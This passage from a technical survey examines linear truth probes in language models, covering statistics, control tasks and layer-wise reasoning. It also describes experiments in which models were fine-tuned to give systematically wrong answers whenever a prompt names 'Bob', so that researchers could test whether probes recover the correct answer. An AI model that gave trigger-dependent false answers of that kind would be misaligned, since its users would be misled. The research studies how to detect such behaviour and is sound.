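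*Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) avoids the choice by feeding the changes between successive layers, for every token, into a small recurrent network. The paper reports better transfer between datasets than with linear probes. Because the classifier isn't linear, its success doesn't show that a truth direction exists.

When studying complexity, accuracy across all layers is more informative than accuracy at any single layer. A researcher who needs one layer should choose it on a separate validation set that mixes plain and negated statements from every level of complexity, because choosing it on the test set inflates the score. If every probe performed at chance and scores varied independently across layers, the highest accuracy among 32 layers on 300 test items would average about 0.57. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the actual inflation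 is smaller, but an isolated peak of 0.56 is still weak evidence.

### Overlap and variance

Poulis and colleagues also plotted the layer-25 activations in two dimensions, with the truth direction as one axis and the direction of greatest remaining variation as the other. True and false statements formed clear clusters for F0 to F2 and for A1. The two groups overlapped heavily for F4, F5, A2 and A3, whose activations Poulis and colleagues describe as "entangled". They also report the share of total variance along the truth direction.

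| Task | Share of variance along the truth direction |
|---|---|
| F0: one fact | 17.01% |
| F1: negation | 13.62% |
| F2: conjunction | 29.30% |
| F3: two-city list | 3.28% |
| F4: five-city list | 1.12% |
| F5: two counts | 1.06% |
| A1: one operation | 1.01% |
| A2: two operations | 0.67% |
| A3: three operations | 0.49% |

The table doesn't support the idea that truth becomes harder to decode because it takes up less of the activation. A1 separates well with a share of 1.01%, while F4 overlaps even though its share is slightly larger, at 1.12%. F3 has about a fifth of F0's share and is still almost perfectly decodable.

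A probe's success depends on the gap between true and false statements relative to their spread along the probe's direction. The share of variance along that direction also depends on everything else that varies, such as the size of the numbers or the names of the cities. In the earlier four-case example, the logistic direction accounts for only 6% of the variance but separates the cases perfectly, while the difference-in-means direction accounts for 56% and misclassifies half of them. Even 0.49% is about 20 times the share of an average direction in 4,096 dimensions.

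The share of variance that components explain depends heavily on which total variance it is measured against. Bürger and colleagues' first two components explained over 60% of the variance after they averaged the activations within each topic and label, but only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations. The overlap in the plots of F4 is real and expected with an AUROC of 0.82, and the share of variance explained adds little to that.

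### Deciding whether a low score is real

The lowest in-task score that Poulis and colleagues single out is 0.59, for three-operation arithmetic under a prompt that asks whether the statement is correct. The test set has 150 true and 150 false statements. A standard approximation for the sampling error of an AUROC is:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₀ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Here A is the AUROC, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of true and false test items, Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₀ = 2A²/(1 + A). For A = 0.59, the standard error is 0.033, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 0.65. The probe is probably better than chance, but it could be barely better or moderately useful.

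The same calculation supports the main result on counting. F4 has 600 test statements, so an AUROC of 0.82 has an interval of about ±0.034, and the drop from F3 is much too large to be sampling error. The small differences between lists of three, four and five cities are harder to interpret. If each version had 600 test statements, we could easily miss a true decline of 0.03 from one length to the next.

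When two probes classify the same statements, for example at neighbouring layers, a paired test is more sensitive than comparing their intervals. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses McNemar's test, which counts only the statements that one probe classifies correctly and the other doesn't. If only the layer-20 probe is right on 40 statements and only the layer-19 probe is right on 20, the statistic is (40 − 20)²/(40 + 20) = 6.7, which exceeds 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level.

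None of this covers errors from too little training data. The arithmetic tasks have only 700 training statements for 4,096 weights, so a probe's training accuracy doesn't show how good its direction is. Zhu and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a probe of this size needs about 40,000 training items to come within 0.05 of the best possible accuracy. But they mistakenly count the possible probes as 2³² times the number of weights, instead of 2³² raised to the power of that number. With the correct count, their formula gives about 73 million items, which is no help in planning an experiment.

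A learning curve is more practical. The researcher trains probes on 100, 200, 400 and 700 statements, tests them all on the same large set, and checks whether the score is still rising at 700. A program can easily generate more arithmetic statements, so the curve can continue to 10,000 or 100,000.

A simple model shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that activations with the same label scatter equally in all d directions, and that the average true and false activations are δ standard deviations apart. A difference-in-means probe trained on N balanced examples then has an expected AUROC of about:

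Φ(δ² / √(2(δ² + 4d/N)))

The function Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term 4d/N is the error in the estimated direction, and it shrinks as N grows. With d = 4,096 and δ = 1.27, the formula gives:

| Training statements | Expected AUROC |
|---|---|
| 700 | 0.59 |
| 1,400 | 0.62 |
| 7,000 | 0.72 |
| 70,000 | 0.80 |
| Unlimited | 0.82 |

So a probe could in principle score 0.59 on activations that support 0.82. The real penalty is probably smaller, because most of the variation in a model's activations lies along far fewer than 4,096 directions. Still, concluding that the model lacks a linear representation of truth for three-step arithmetic would be premature before someone has plotted the curve. The table is also a reason not to compare A3 directly with F4, which had twice as many training statements.

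Small training sets can make truth directions look unstable too. Poulis and colleagues compared probes from different layers and found that the directions for F0 to F3 stabilize in the later layers, while those for the counting and arithmetic tasks do so less clearly. Some of this instability may be noise in the probe weights. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each of their probes five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two least similar versions of a probe had a median cosine of 0.82, compared with 0.99 when the direction was computed as the difference between the class averages. Training two probes on separate halves of the data at a single layer would show how high a cosine to expect when the underlying direction is the same.

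### Checking what produced a high score

High scores can also mislead, because a flexible probe might learn a distinction that the model doesn't represent. Bao and colleagues tested this by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. They trained four kinds of probe on layer-12 activations for 70% of their statements about animal classes. The AUROCs were 0.50 for logistic regression, 0.50 for a support vector machine (another linear classifier), 0.52 for a small neural network and 0.58 for difference-in-means. With the model's real weights, all four probes scored 1.0.

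The 0.58 is no cause for concern. Bürger and colleagues list 164 statements in this dataset, which leaves about 49 for testing, and with so few, chance alone could move an AUROC by 0.16. The control shows that the distinction comes from the model's training, at least for this task. It would be worth repeating at every level of complexity, because a random network might preserve a cue such as a telltale digit in one task but not another. The control can't reveal whether the probe relies on a learned feature other than truth, such as whether a city and a country belong together.

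Another common check is to retrain the probe on random labels, which is useful mainly for finding leaks between the training and test sets. It can't show whether the original probe learned spurious correlations, because shuffling the labels destroys those along with the real ones, and accuracy should fall to chance either way. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) cites such a fall in validation accuracy as evidence that its probes for valid reasoning had not learned spurious correlations, but the original probes dropped to chance or below on a held-out group of cases that had fooled the model.

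In a starker example, *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports that differences in the format of the problems explained all of its probes' accuracy. The probes separated deductive, inductive and abductive problems with 100% accuracy at layer 32, and none of 5,000 random relabellings came close.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used random labels in a more informative way. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words, and what it memorises still works on test sentences. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

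| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have reached that accuracy largely by memorising words, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

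For the city tasks, a researcher could give each country a random label and train a probe to predict the label of the country named in the statement. If this probe were almost as accurate as the truth probe, the truth probe's accuracy might come partly from memorising countries.

The control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the model had random weights. A layer where a probe can easily identify individual words will therefore look less selective, even with the same probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are a poor stand-in for natural language because their ideal solution is a lookup table. Selectivity is best used to compare probes on the same activations.

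Mehrafarin and Konstas adapt the idea to test how much their probes rely on an activation's position. The probes take single activations from a model's written reasoning and predict whether inserting each one into a run without reasoning produces the right answer. Earlier activations succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by inferring position. As a control, they shuffle the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels. At layer 29 of Llama-3.1-8B, the real probes have an average AUROC of 0.836 and the shuffled controls 0.552, so position explains only a small part of the result.

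The same method works for any cue a researcher can name. In F4, the researcher would shuffle the true and false labels among statements that give the same number, separately in the training and test sets, and retrain the probe. A control score well above 0.5 would mean that the stated number partly predicts whether a statement is true.

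## Finding out why accuracy falls

A probe may do worse on complex statements because of a limitation in the model or in the probe. If the model never computes whether a statement is true, no probe can recover the answer. If the model does compute it but the probe fails to detect it, a better probe might help. The AUROC of 0.82 on F4, the five-city counting task, is compatible with both explanations.

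### Five possible causes

A probe can lose accuracy for at least five reasons, and several may apply at once. The model may never compute the answer, or may compute it in a later layer than the probe reads. It may hold the result at another token, or encode it in a form that no weighted sum can recover. The researcher may also have trained the probe on too few statements.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it | Result that counts against it |
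|---|---|---|---|
| The model never computes the answer | Ask the model to judge the same statements | Its answers are no better than the probe's | Its answers are much better than the probe's |
| It computes the answer too late | Probe every later layer | A later layer scores much higher | Scores stay flat up to the last layer |
| The result is at another token | Probe the other tokens | Another token scores higher | No other token scores higher |
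| The encoding is nonlinear | Train a small nonlinear probe | It beats anything built from linear probes | It does no better, even with plenty of data |
| The probe had too little data | Plot a learning curve | The score is still rising at the largest training set | The score has levelled off |

Two other tools help locate the problem. Probes for intermediate values, such as the number of German cities in a list, show how far the model has got in the computation. Activation patching, which Marks and Tegmark used on the Toronto and Chicago sentences, swaps activations between runs to show whether the model uses the information at that point.

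### Comparing the probe with the model's answers

The easiest test is to ask the model for a one-word verdict on whether each statement is true. The model shouldn't write out any reasoning first, because that would give it more computation than went into the probed activation. The verdict and the probe should also use the same prompt, because a model that only has to predict what follows a sentence may not finish a count that it would finish if asked whether the sentence is true.

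This comparison is especially informative at the last layer. To choose between "True" and "False", a model such as Llama rescales its final activation and computes a weighted sum for each word. The difference between the two sets of weights is a linear probe, and the rescaling doesn't change which word scores higher. So if the model's answers are 95% accurate, some linear probe must also be 95% accurate at the last layer of the token where the model answers. If a trained probe there reaches only 75%, the cause can't be nonlinear encoding and is probably too little training data. This argument doesn't apply to earlier layers, or to a statement that the model hasn't been asked to judge.

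In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) give a clear case of a model that never computes the answer. They trained 12-layer transformers on single facts about 1,000 invented entities, and on two-step questions about 90% of those entities. They then asked two-step questions about the other 10%. Models trained to answer directly got none of these right, although they were perfect on the entities from the training questions. Models trained to write out the intermediate steps got all of them right. The training data included every fact needed, so the direct models failed to combine the facts.

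The failure depended on the task. When the models had to sort three unfamiliar entities by an attribute such as height, they scored 18% when answering directly and 92% after writing out steps. When they only had to pick the largest or smallest of three, they scored 91% directly and 96% with steps.

A truth probe trained on the familiar entities in such a model might score very well on them but fail on unfamiliar ones. That failure wouldn't be evidence against the truth direction, because the model would have no answer for the probe to find. It's therefore important to collect the model's own answers to the statements where the probe fails, rather than assume that good performance on other statements carries over.

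### Values that a model never compares

A model can encode all the information needed to judge a statement without computing whether it is true. To verify an F4 statement, the model has to compare the actual count, c, with the stated number, s. If it encodes both linearly but never compares them, the score from any linear probe is a sum a(c) + b(s), where the first term depends only on c and the second only on s.

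| Actual count c | Stated number s | Label | Probe score | Example: a(1) = 0, a(2) = 3, b(1) = 0, b(2) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | true | a(1) + b(1) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | true | a(2) + b(2) | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | false | a(1) + b(2) | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | false | a(2) + b(1) | 3 |

The scores of the two true statements add up to a(1) + a(2) + b(1) + b(2), and so do the scores of the two false ones. To separate the classes, a probe would have to score both true statements above both false ones, which would make the totals differ. As with the eight-city lists, the AUROC is 0.5 whatever the weights, so neither more data nor a different way of training a linear probe would help.

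Separate probes for c and s would both work perfectly on this model, while a probe for truth would do poorly. This pattern is the sign that the comparison between c and s is missing.

A nonlinear probe would also succeed, because (c − s)² is 0 for the true statements and 1 for the false ones. But the probe itself would be comparing c and s, so its success wouldn't show that the model encodes truth nonlinearly. A useful baseline is to decode c and s with two linear probes and label the statement true if the decoded values match. Only a nonlinear probe that clearly beats this baseline has found information beyond c and s.

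It is unclear how often models encode truth nonlinearly. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) argue that a model doing deduction must keep truth values linearly accessible, because it has to check whether each rule's premises hold. They also accept that a linear readout can't always recover a feature that a network represents linearly. Their argument seems stronger for intermediate results than for the truth of a whole statement, which the model may not use again unless someone asks about it.

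Vompa and Tammet warn that sufficiently powerful nonlinear methods can match any network to any algorithm, even when the network can't do the task. Nonlinear probes also need far more data than linear ones. A probe that uses every square and pairwise product of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million weights, but F4 has only 1,400 training statements. A more practical approach is to reduce each activation to its components along a few directions, including those of the probes for c and s, and then train a small nonlinear probe on these components.

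### Why steps take layers

Each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. To answer "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?", a model that hasn't memorised the answer must first find Jennifer's teacher, then look up that person's instructor in a later layer. Written reasoning relaxes this limit because each new token goes through all the layers again, with the earlier results already in the text.

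Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) observed this in small GPT-2-style models in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. They invented 500 people linked by 20 relations such as "teacher" and trained models from scratch to answer questions that chained two, three or four relations (called "hops"). With enough data, the models reached 100% accuracy on held-out four-hop questions.

Linear probes on the four-hop model recovered all four people in the chain from the final token, but not consistently from any other token. Yao and colleagues then patched in activations from questions that differed in only one of those people. Changing the first person had the most effect in layer 1, changing the second had its main effect in layers 2 and 3, and changing the third and fourth had theirs in deeper layers. The model was looking up the people one after another across its layers.

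Learning this took 20,000 training questions for two hops, 200,000 for three and 2 million for four. But when Yao and colleagues fixed the first two relations, 20,000 questions were enough for four hops. The main obstacle was therefore the number of possible combinations, which grows as 20 to the power of the number of hops. A pretrained model might well have enough layers for a four-step task and still fail because its training data contained too few combinations.

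Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of layers:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here L is the number of layers, k the number of hops, p the number of bits used to store each number, d the length of an activation, and H the number of attention heads in each layer. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. The theorem assumes that each head draws on the same tokens whichever person the question starts from, and that k is at most the number of people minus two. It holds only for some sets of relations, since others allow shortcuts.

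The proof counts how many bits of information about the relations the model can use. In "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer? Answer:", the relations come before the name, so the activations over the relations can't depend on the name. Any information the model uses about the relations has to reach the last four tokens ("Jennifer? Answer:") through the attention heads. With L layers and H heads per layer, each head delivers one vector of pd bits per token, which makes at most 4LpdH bits in total. For some sets of relations, k hops can combine into at least 2^(k/2) different mappings from starting person to answer, and telling them apart takes at least k/2 bits. Setting 4LpdH ≥ k/2 gives the bound.

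The bound is extremely loose for real models. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers per activation and 32 heads per layer. With 16 bits per number, 8pdH is about 16.8 million, so the theorem rules out a single layer only for chains of more than about 16.8 million hops. It shows that depth must eventually grow with the number of hops if the rest of the model stays the same size. The patching results are much better evidence about what happens with four hops.

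Deduction depends on the number of layers in a similar way. Vompa and Tammet trained small transformers on puzzles made of facts and if-then rules, with proofs up to six steps long. As they increased the number of layers from 8 to 128, direct answers became as accurate as answers given after written reasoning. On proofs longer than six steps, written reasoning remained more accurate. Linear probes that tested whether a statement was provable also improved with more layers, while extra capacity within each layer brought no consistent benefit. These models had unusual help, including training on written proofs and extra inputs that marked each token's logical role, so an ordinary model may need more layers for the same proof.

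### How late an answer can appear

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) shows that a researcher could easily mistake an answer that appears late for one that never appears. The models receive a shuffled list of links that form a ring of 16 nodes, and must report the node a given number of hops from a starting point. The researchers probed for every node along the way, and counted a node as decodable when a linear probe beat a shuffled-label control by at least 50 percentage points.

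In one 32-layer transformer that learned the task, none of these nodes was decodable in the first 25 layers on four-hop questions. All three intermediate nodes and the answer became decodable between layers 26 and 30. The same architecture trained at a higher learning rate never learned the task. Its accuracy on these questions was between 7% and 17%, compared with about 6% for guessing, and at most the first node ever became decodable. Someone who probed only the first 25 layers would have found none of the nodes in either network, but could have distinguished the two networks by their accuracy.

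Sesodia and colleagues were mainly interested in looped transformers, which send each token through the same block of layers several times. In a model that ran a block of four layers eight times, again 32 layers in all, the nodes became decodable one after another, and the answer was decodable by layer 16. On eight-hop questions, this model made about one hop per pass. A model with only four passes fitted several hops into a single pass, so the number of passes alone doesn't show how many steps a network can take.

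Their results also show that a failed probe for an intermediate value is hard to interpret. One looped model had the answer by its tenth pass, although hops two to seven never became decodable. The model may have reached the answer another way, or encoded those nodes in a way that the probes missed. Intermediate values can also become harder to decode after the model uses them. In the model with eight passes, a node's decodability fell below half its peak after about two more passes. Researchers should therefore look for intermediate values at every layer, not only where the final answer appears.

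### Results at other tokens

Most truth probes read the final token, and in the four-hop models of Yao and colleagues that was the right place. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a model that spreads its work out. Between the question and the answer, it has six extra positions where it passes activations forward instead of writing words. Its simplest task has two steps, with all results reduced to remainders after division by 50:

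s₂ = x₁x₂ + 1, then s₃ = s₂x₃ + 1

The intermediate result s₂ was decodable at all six extra positions. The last input, x₃, was not decodable at any of them, but a probe at the answer token gave it a probability of about 0.85. A probe at any single extra position would therefore have had only one of the two numbers needed for the answer.

Liang and Pan then changed x₂, which made the model answer incorrectly, and restored the original activations at one position at a time. Restoring them at the marker just before the extra positions recovered 100% of the lost accuracy. Restoring them at the first and second extra positions recovered around 80% and 70%. Restoring them at later positions recovered none, even though s₂ was still decodable there. A successful probe for an intermediate value therefore doesn't show that the model is still using that value at that point.

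Longer chains left fewer traces. With four or more steps, Liang and Pan could reliably decode only the last one or two intermediate results.

In the statement "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Munich, Cairo, Lyon, Hamburg, Delhi", only "Delhi" and the full stop come late enough to encode whether the statement is true, unless the researcher adds words after it. Earlier tokens can still encode intermediate results. The token for Munich might encode that Munich is in Germany, and the token for Hamburg might encode a running count of two. If a probe can decode the individual facts but not a total, the model has probably retrieved the facts without adding them up.

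Patching can test whether those parts affect the model's verdict. The researcher prompts the model for a verdict, replaces the activation for "Hamburg" with one from a run with "Madrid" in the same position, and checks whether the verdict changes. Repeating this at each layer shows where the verdict stops depending on the activation at that token, and so where to look next for the count.

### Telling a weak signal from a poor fit

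A learning curve is the most direct test for a shortage of training data. Another test is to reuse a probe trained at a point in the network where the signal is stronger. Kirin (2026) did this in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* with Ouro-RLTT, a looped model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token.

Kirin trained linear probes to rank finished candidate answers to the same question. The labels record answer quality across five domains, including coding and alignment, so this doesn't test whether probes can tell true statements from false ones. At layer 8, the probe's top choice was among the best candidates 40% of the time on the first pass, 56% on the second and 63% on the third, compared with 28% for a random choice.

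The control probes weaken the first-pass result. These probes, trained on shuffled labels, scored between 33% and 42%, which is above chance, and Kirin couldn't explain why. The layer-8 probe beat its control by only 6 percentage points on the first pass, compared with 19 on the fourth.

Probes trained on the first pass did 11 to 21 points worse on the fourth than probes trained there. Probes trained on the fourth pass worked almost as well on the first as probes trained there: they were 5 points worse at layer 8, about 2 points worse at layer 16 and 1 point better at layer 24. If the model encoded quality in unrelated directions on the two passes, these probes would have fallen to chance. Kirin concludes that the first pass most likely contains a faint version of the same signal, and that a probe trained on it gets the direction wrong. A change in the scale of the activations, or the probes'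 short training, could also produce this pattern.

The same exchange is worth trying between layers of an ordinary model. If a probe trained at layer 25 classifies layer 18's activations more accurately than the probe trained at layer 18, the layer 18 probe was poorly fitted. If it doesn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because Vompa and Tammet found that directions rotate from layer to layer in their models and matched only after they undid the rotation.

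### Applying the tests to F4

Poulis and colleagues argue that because truth is linearly decodable in F4, the model doesn't lack the ability to do the task. An AUROC of 0.82 shows that the activation contains some information about truth, but they didn't measure the model's answers, and two very different situations would give the same score.

In one case, the model can determine whether 40% of the statements are true or false and has no information about the rest. A probe would then misrank a true–false pair only if both statements were among the other 60%, and then only half the time, so its AUROC would be 1 − 0.6²/2 = 0.82. The model's own verdicts would be about 70% correct.

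In the other case, the best direction in the activations would give an AUROC of 0.95, but 1,400 training statements are too few to find it. Under the simple model of sampling error used earlier for arithmetic, a probe would again score about 0.82. If the language model's verdicts made full use of the same information, about 88% of them would be correct. With 600 test statements, the standard error on the language model's accuracy would be less than 2 percentage points, so asking for verdicts could easily distinguish these two cases.

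Part of the 0.82 might come from the actual count alone, without any comparison to the stated number. Poulis and colleagues balanced the stated numbers, but they don't mention balancing the actual counts among the false statements. If every false list contained exactly one city from the named country, while the true lists ranged evenly from zero to four, the actual count alone would give an AUROC of 0.70. Giving the true and false statements the same distribution of actual counts would remove this cue.

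Poulis and colleagues' F4 probes never scored much above 0.8 at any layer, which rules out the simplest explanation based on a late answer, that the probe only needed to read a later layer. The model might still need more layers than it has. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that truth could be spread over other tokens or encoded nonlinearly, and they don't report a learning curve. Adding an instruction to judge the statement lowered the best score on some tasks, so it isn't clear that the model simply needed to be asked.

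The next experiment should collect one-word verdicts from the model and train probes for the actual count and the stated number. If about 70% of the verdicts are correct and the actual count is hard to decode, the model is probably failing to count. If both numbers are easy to decode but the verdicts are still poor, it is probably failing to compare them. If 95% of the verdicts are correct, the model can do the task when asked. The researcher should then retrain the truth probe under the same prompt, with more statements and at the token where the model answers.

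## Testing a probe on harder examples of the same task

A probe trained on easy examples that people can label may fail on the hard examples they want to use it on, even if it scores well on held-out easy examples. The cleanest test of this changes only the difficulty of the examples and keeps the required steps the same. Poulis and colleagues add steps when they move probes between their tasks, which changes the task as well as the difficulty.

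### Comparing easy-trained and hard-trained probes

The researcher ranks a task's examples by difficulty, then trains one probe on the easiest quarter and another on the hardest quarter. Both training sets have the same number of examples and balanced labels. Both probes classify the same held-out examples from the hardest quarter.

Suppose the easy-trained probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on easy examples and 0.78 on hard ones. If the hard-trained probe scores 0.79 on the hard examples, the easy-trained probe does almost as well as a probe trained on them, and the activations probably contain less linear information about hard examples. If it scores 0.93, the activations contain the information, but the direction learned from easy examples misses much of it. The easy-trained probe's scores alone can't distinguish these situations.

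Even if a probe still ranks true statements above false ones on harder examples, it may need a new threshold, as Azaria and Mitchell's classifier did on sentences written by a model. Setting that threshold requires labelled hard examples.

### Models that give wrong answers to "Bob"

The original experiment, by Mallen and colleagues, is a stricter test because the probe has to work on hard examples where the model's own output is wrong. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each of eight models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of their 12 datasets, making 96 fine-tuned models. They trained each one to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a fixed wrong rule when it contained "Bob".

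| Dataset | What makes an example hard | How "Bob" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | The smaller operand is large | Accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high |
| Hemisphere (is a city in the northern one?) | The city has few people | Goes by whether the city's longitude is above zero |
| Authors | The book has few Goodreads ratings | Accepts any author with the right first name |
| Science questions | Other models give the right answer a low probability | Accepts any answer that appears in the accompanying passage |

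In Alice's prompts the correct answer and the model's output are nearly always the same, so a probe trained there could learn to track either one. In Bob's prompts they differ wherever Bob makes an error, and a probe will repeat those errors if it tracks the output but not if it tracks the correct answer. The main test trains probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's examples and applies them to the hardest quarter of Bob's.

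Mallen and colleagues compared seven linear methods. Three use the activation at the end of the prompt: logistic regression, difference-in-means and linear discriminant analysis, which is difference-in-means with the covariance correction described earlier. The other four use contrast pairs, which are two copies of the prompt, each followed by one of the two possible answers. These four are logistic regression and difference-in-means again, contrast-consistent search (CCS), and contrastive representation clustering (CRC), a simpler relative of CCS that uses the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. CCS and CRC need labels only to decide which end of the direction means "true". Mallen and colleagues chose the layer for each probe with the Earliest Informative Layer rule.

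### Performance gap recovered

Mallen and colleagues summarise transfer with a measure called performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a final-layer probe trained on Bob's wrong labels in Bob's prompts, scored against the correct answers. The ceiling is the same measure for a final-layer probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. A PGR of 0 means the probe predicts the correct answers no better than one trained to imitate Bob, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as the ceiling probe.

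The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, had an average AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard examples. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so the method recovered (0.79 − 0.53)/(0.87 − 0.53) = 76% of the gap between them. Mallen and colleagues report 75%, and the difference is due to rounding.

The missing 25% isn't purely a loss from moving to harder cases, because the ceiling in this formula isn't a probe trained on Bob's hard examples. A closer comparison is a logistic probe that Mallen and colleagues trained with correct labels on final-layer activations from Bob's prompts. It reached about 0.862, compared with 0.867 in Alice's, so the activations still contained information about the correct labels when the model was giving wrong answers. The best probe trained on easy examples scored about 0.07 lower than the one trained on Bob's prompts, though this gap is approximate because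 the two probes used different layers.

PGR varies widely between datasets and can be misleading on its own. The last column below is back-calculated from the published, rounded figures for logistic regression on contrast pairs.

| Dataset | Floor | Ceiling | PGR | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
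| Capitals | 0.89 | 0.93 | −1.03 | 0.85 |
| Hemisphere | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Squaring | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Subtraction | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Modular addition | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

The capitals probe ranks hard examples well despite its negative PGR. Its floor is high because Bob's rule of picking the most populous city in the region is usually right. The modular addition probe has a fairly good PGR but is barely better than chance, because even the ceiling is only 0.60. On the authors task, the floor and ceiling both round to 0.64, so the published PGR of −2.76 is almost meaningless.

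A floor below 0.5 causes another problem, since a probe that scores at random then gets a positive PGR. On squaring, an AUROC of 0.5 would give a PGR of (0.5 − 0.26)/(0.82 − 0.26) = 0.43, which is more than half of the 0.75 in the table. Anyone reporting PGR should also report the AUROC, floor and ceiling.

### Which probes transfer best

Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Alice's examples and tested them on Bob's, with every difficulty included in both sets. Comparing the two experiments shows roughly how much the change in difficulty lowers each method's performance.

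| Method | PGR, all difficulties | PGR, easy to hard | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Logistic regression, contrast pairs | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Difference-in-means, contrast pairs | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| CCS | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| CRC | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.12 |

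Plain difference-in-means loses about half as much as the others. Mallen and colleagues found the same pattern when they used only Alice's prompts and varied the difficulty. Training on easy examples made the probes slightly worse on hard ones, and difference-in-means transferred better than the usual linear classifiers.

One plausible reason is that logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel whatever else varies in the training data, as in the four-case example. A tilt fitted to small numbers or famous books may not work for large numbers or obscure ones. Difference-in-means makes no such adjustment, so it is less accurate on easy examples but avoids this source of error on harder ones.

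Mallen and colleagues favour a causal explanation. They reflected activations across each probe's direction:

h′ = h − 2((h − mean) · w)w

Reflecting an activation along w, scaled to length 1, reverses the sign of the probe's score and leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged. Reflecting along the difference-in-means direction affected the model's answers much more than reflecting along the logistic or discriminant directions. A direction the model uses to produce its answers may be more likely to keep its meaning on new examples. But the effects were fairly small in the middle layers, where difference-in-means transferred best, so this evidence is only suggestive.

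Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, repeated the experiment on 11 of the datasets with two models of about 3 billion parameters. One was a transformer, BTLM, and the other was Mamba, a recurrent network, which carries a fixed-size summary of the text forward from token to token. Difference-in-means had the highest average AUROC on Bob's hard examples in both, at 0.75 for BTLM and 0.78 for Mamba. Ordinary logistic regression scored 0.69 and 0.76. Logistic regression on contrast pairs, the winner in the original experiment, scored 0.71 and 0.76. (The paper's summary table gives 0.52 for BTLM, which seems to be the squaring result copied by mistake, since the 11 datasets average 0.71.)

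Every probe failed on squaring, scoring between 0.47 and 0.54, although the models themselves scored about 0.77 on hard squares in Alice's prompts. The rule for choosing the layer may be partly responsible, because it picks an early layer using only easy examples, and a model may need more layers to square a large number than a small one. Testing the easy-trained probes at every layer would show whether this was the cause.

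### Stronger models and varied wording

PGR was higher for more capable models. For Mistral 7B, logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered 87% of the gap, compared with the average of 75%. This is encouraging for using probes on stronger models, though the largest model tested had only 12 billion parameters.

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned most of the models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. When they updated all the weights instead, PGR for the best method fell from 0.76 to 0.69. These probes may work less well the more heavily a developer has trained a model to give wrong answers.

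Varying the wording of the prompts lowered the PGR of the best supervised probe on Mistral 7B only slightly, from 0.87 to 0.83. The two unsupervised methods fell to about zero, CCS from 0.67 to −0.01 and CRC from 0.59 to 0.06. Putting the varied text inside a standard frame that always ended with the same question recovered most of the loss for CCS and all of it for CRC.

### Why more data hurt the unsupervised probes

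Unsupervised probes are appealing because researchers can train them on hard examples that nobody can label. Mallen and colleagues trained two such probes, CCS and CRC, on all the examples, easy and hard, from both Alice's and Bob's prompts. Average PGR on Bob's hard examples fell from 0.54 to 0.15 for CCS and from 0.54 to 0.36 for CRC, even though the researchers used correct labels to decide which end of each direction counted as true.

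The CCS objective helps explain why, because it rewards any feature that takes opposite values for the two possible answers. Both truth and "the answer this character would give" do this. On Alice's easy examples the two features match, so learning either one gives a good truth probe. Once Bob's examples are included, the features differ, and the objective does not favour truth over the character's answer.

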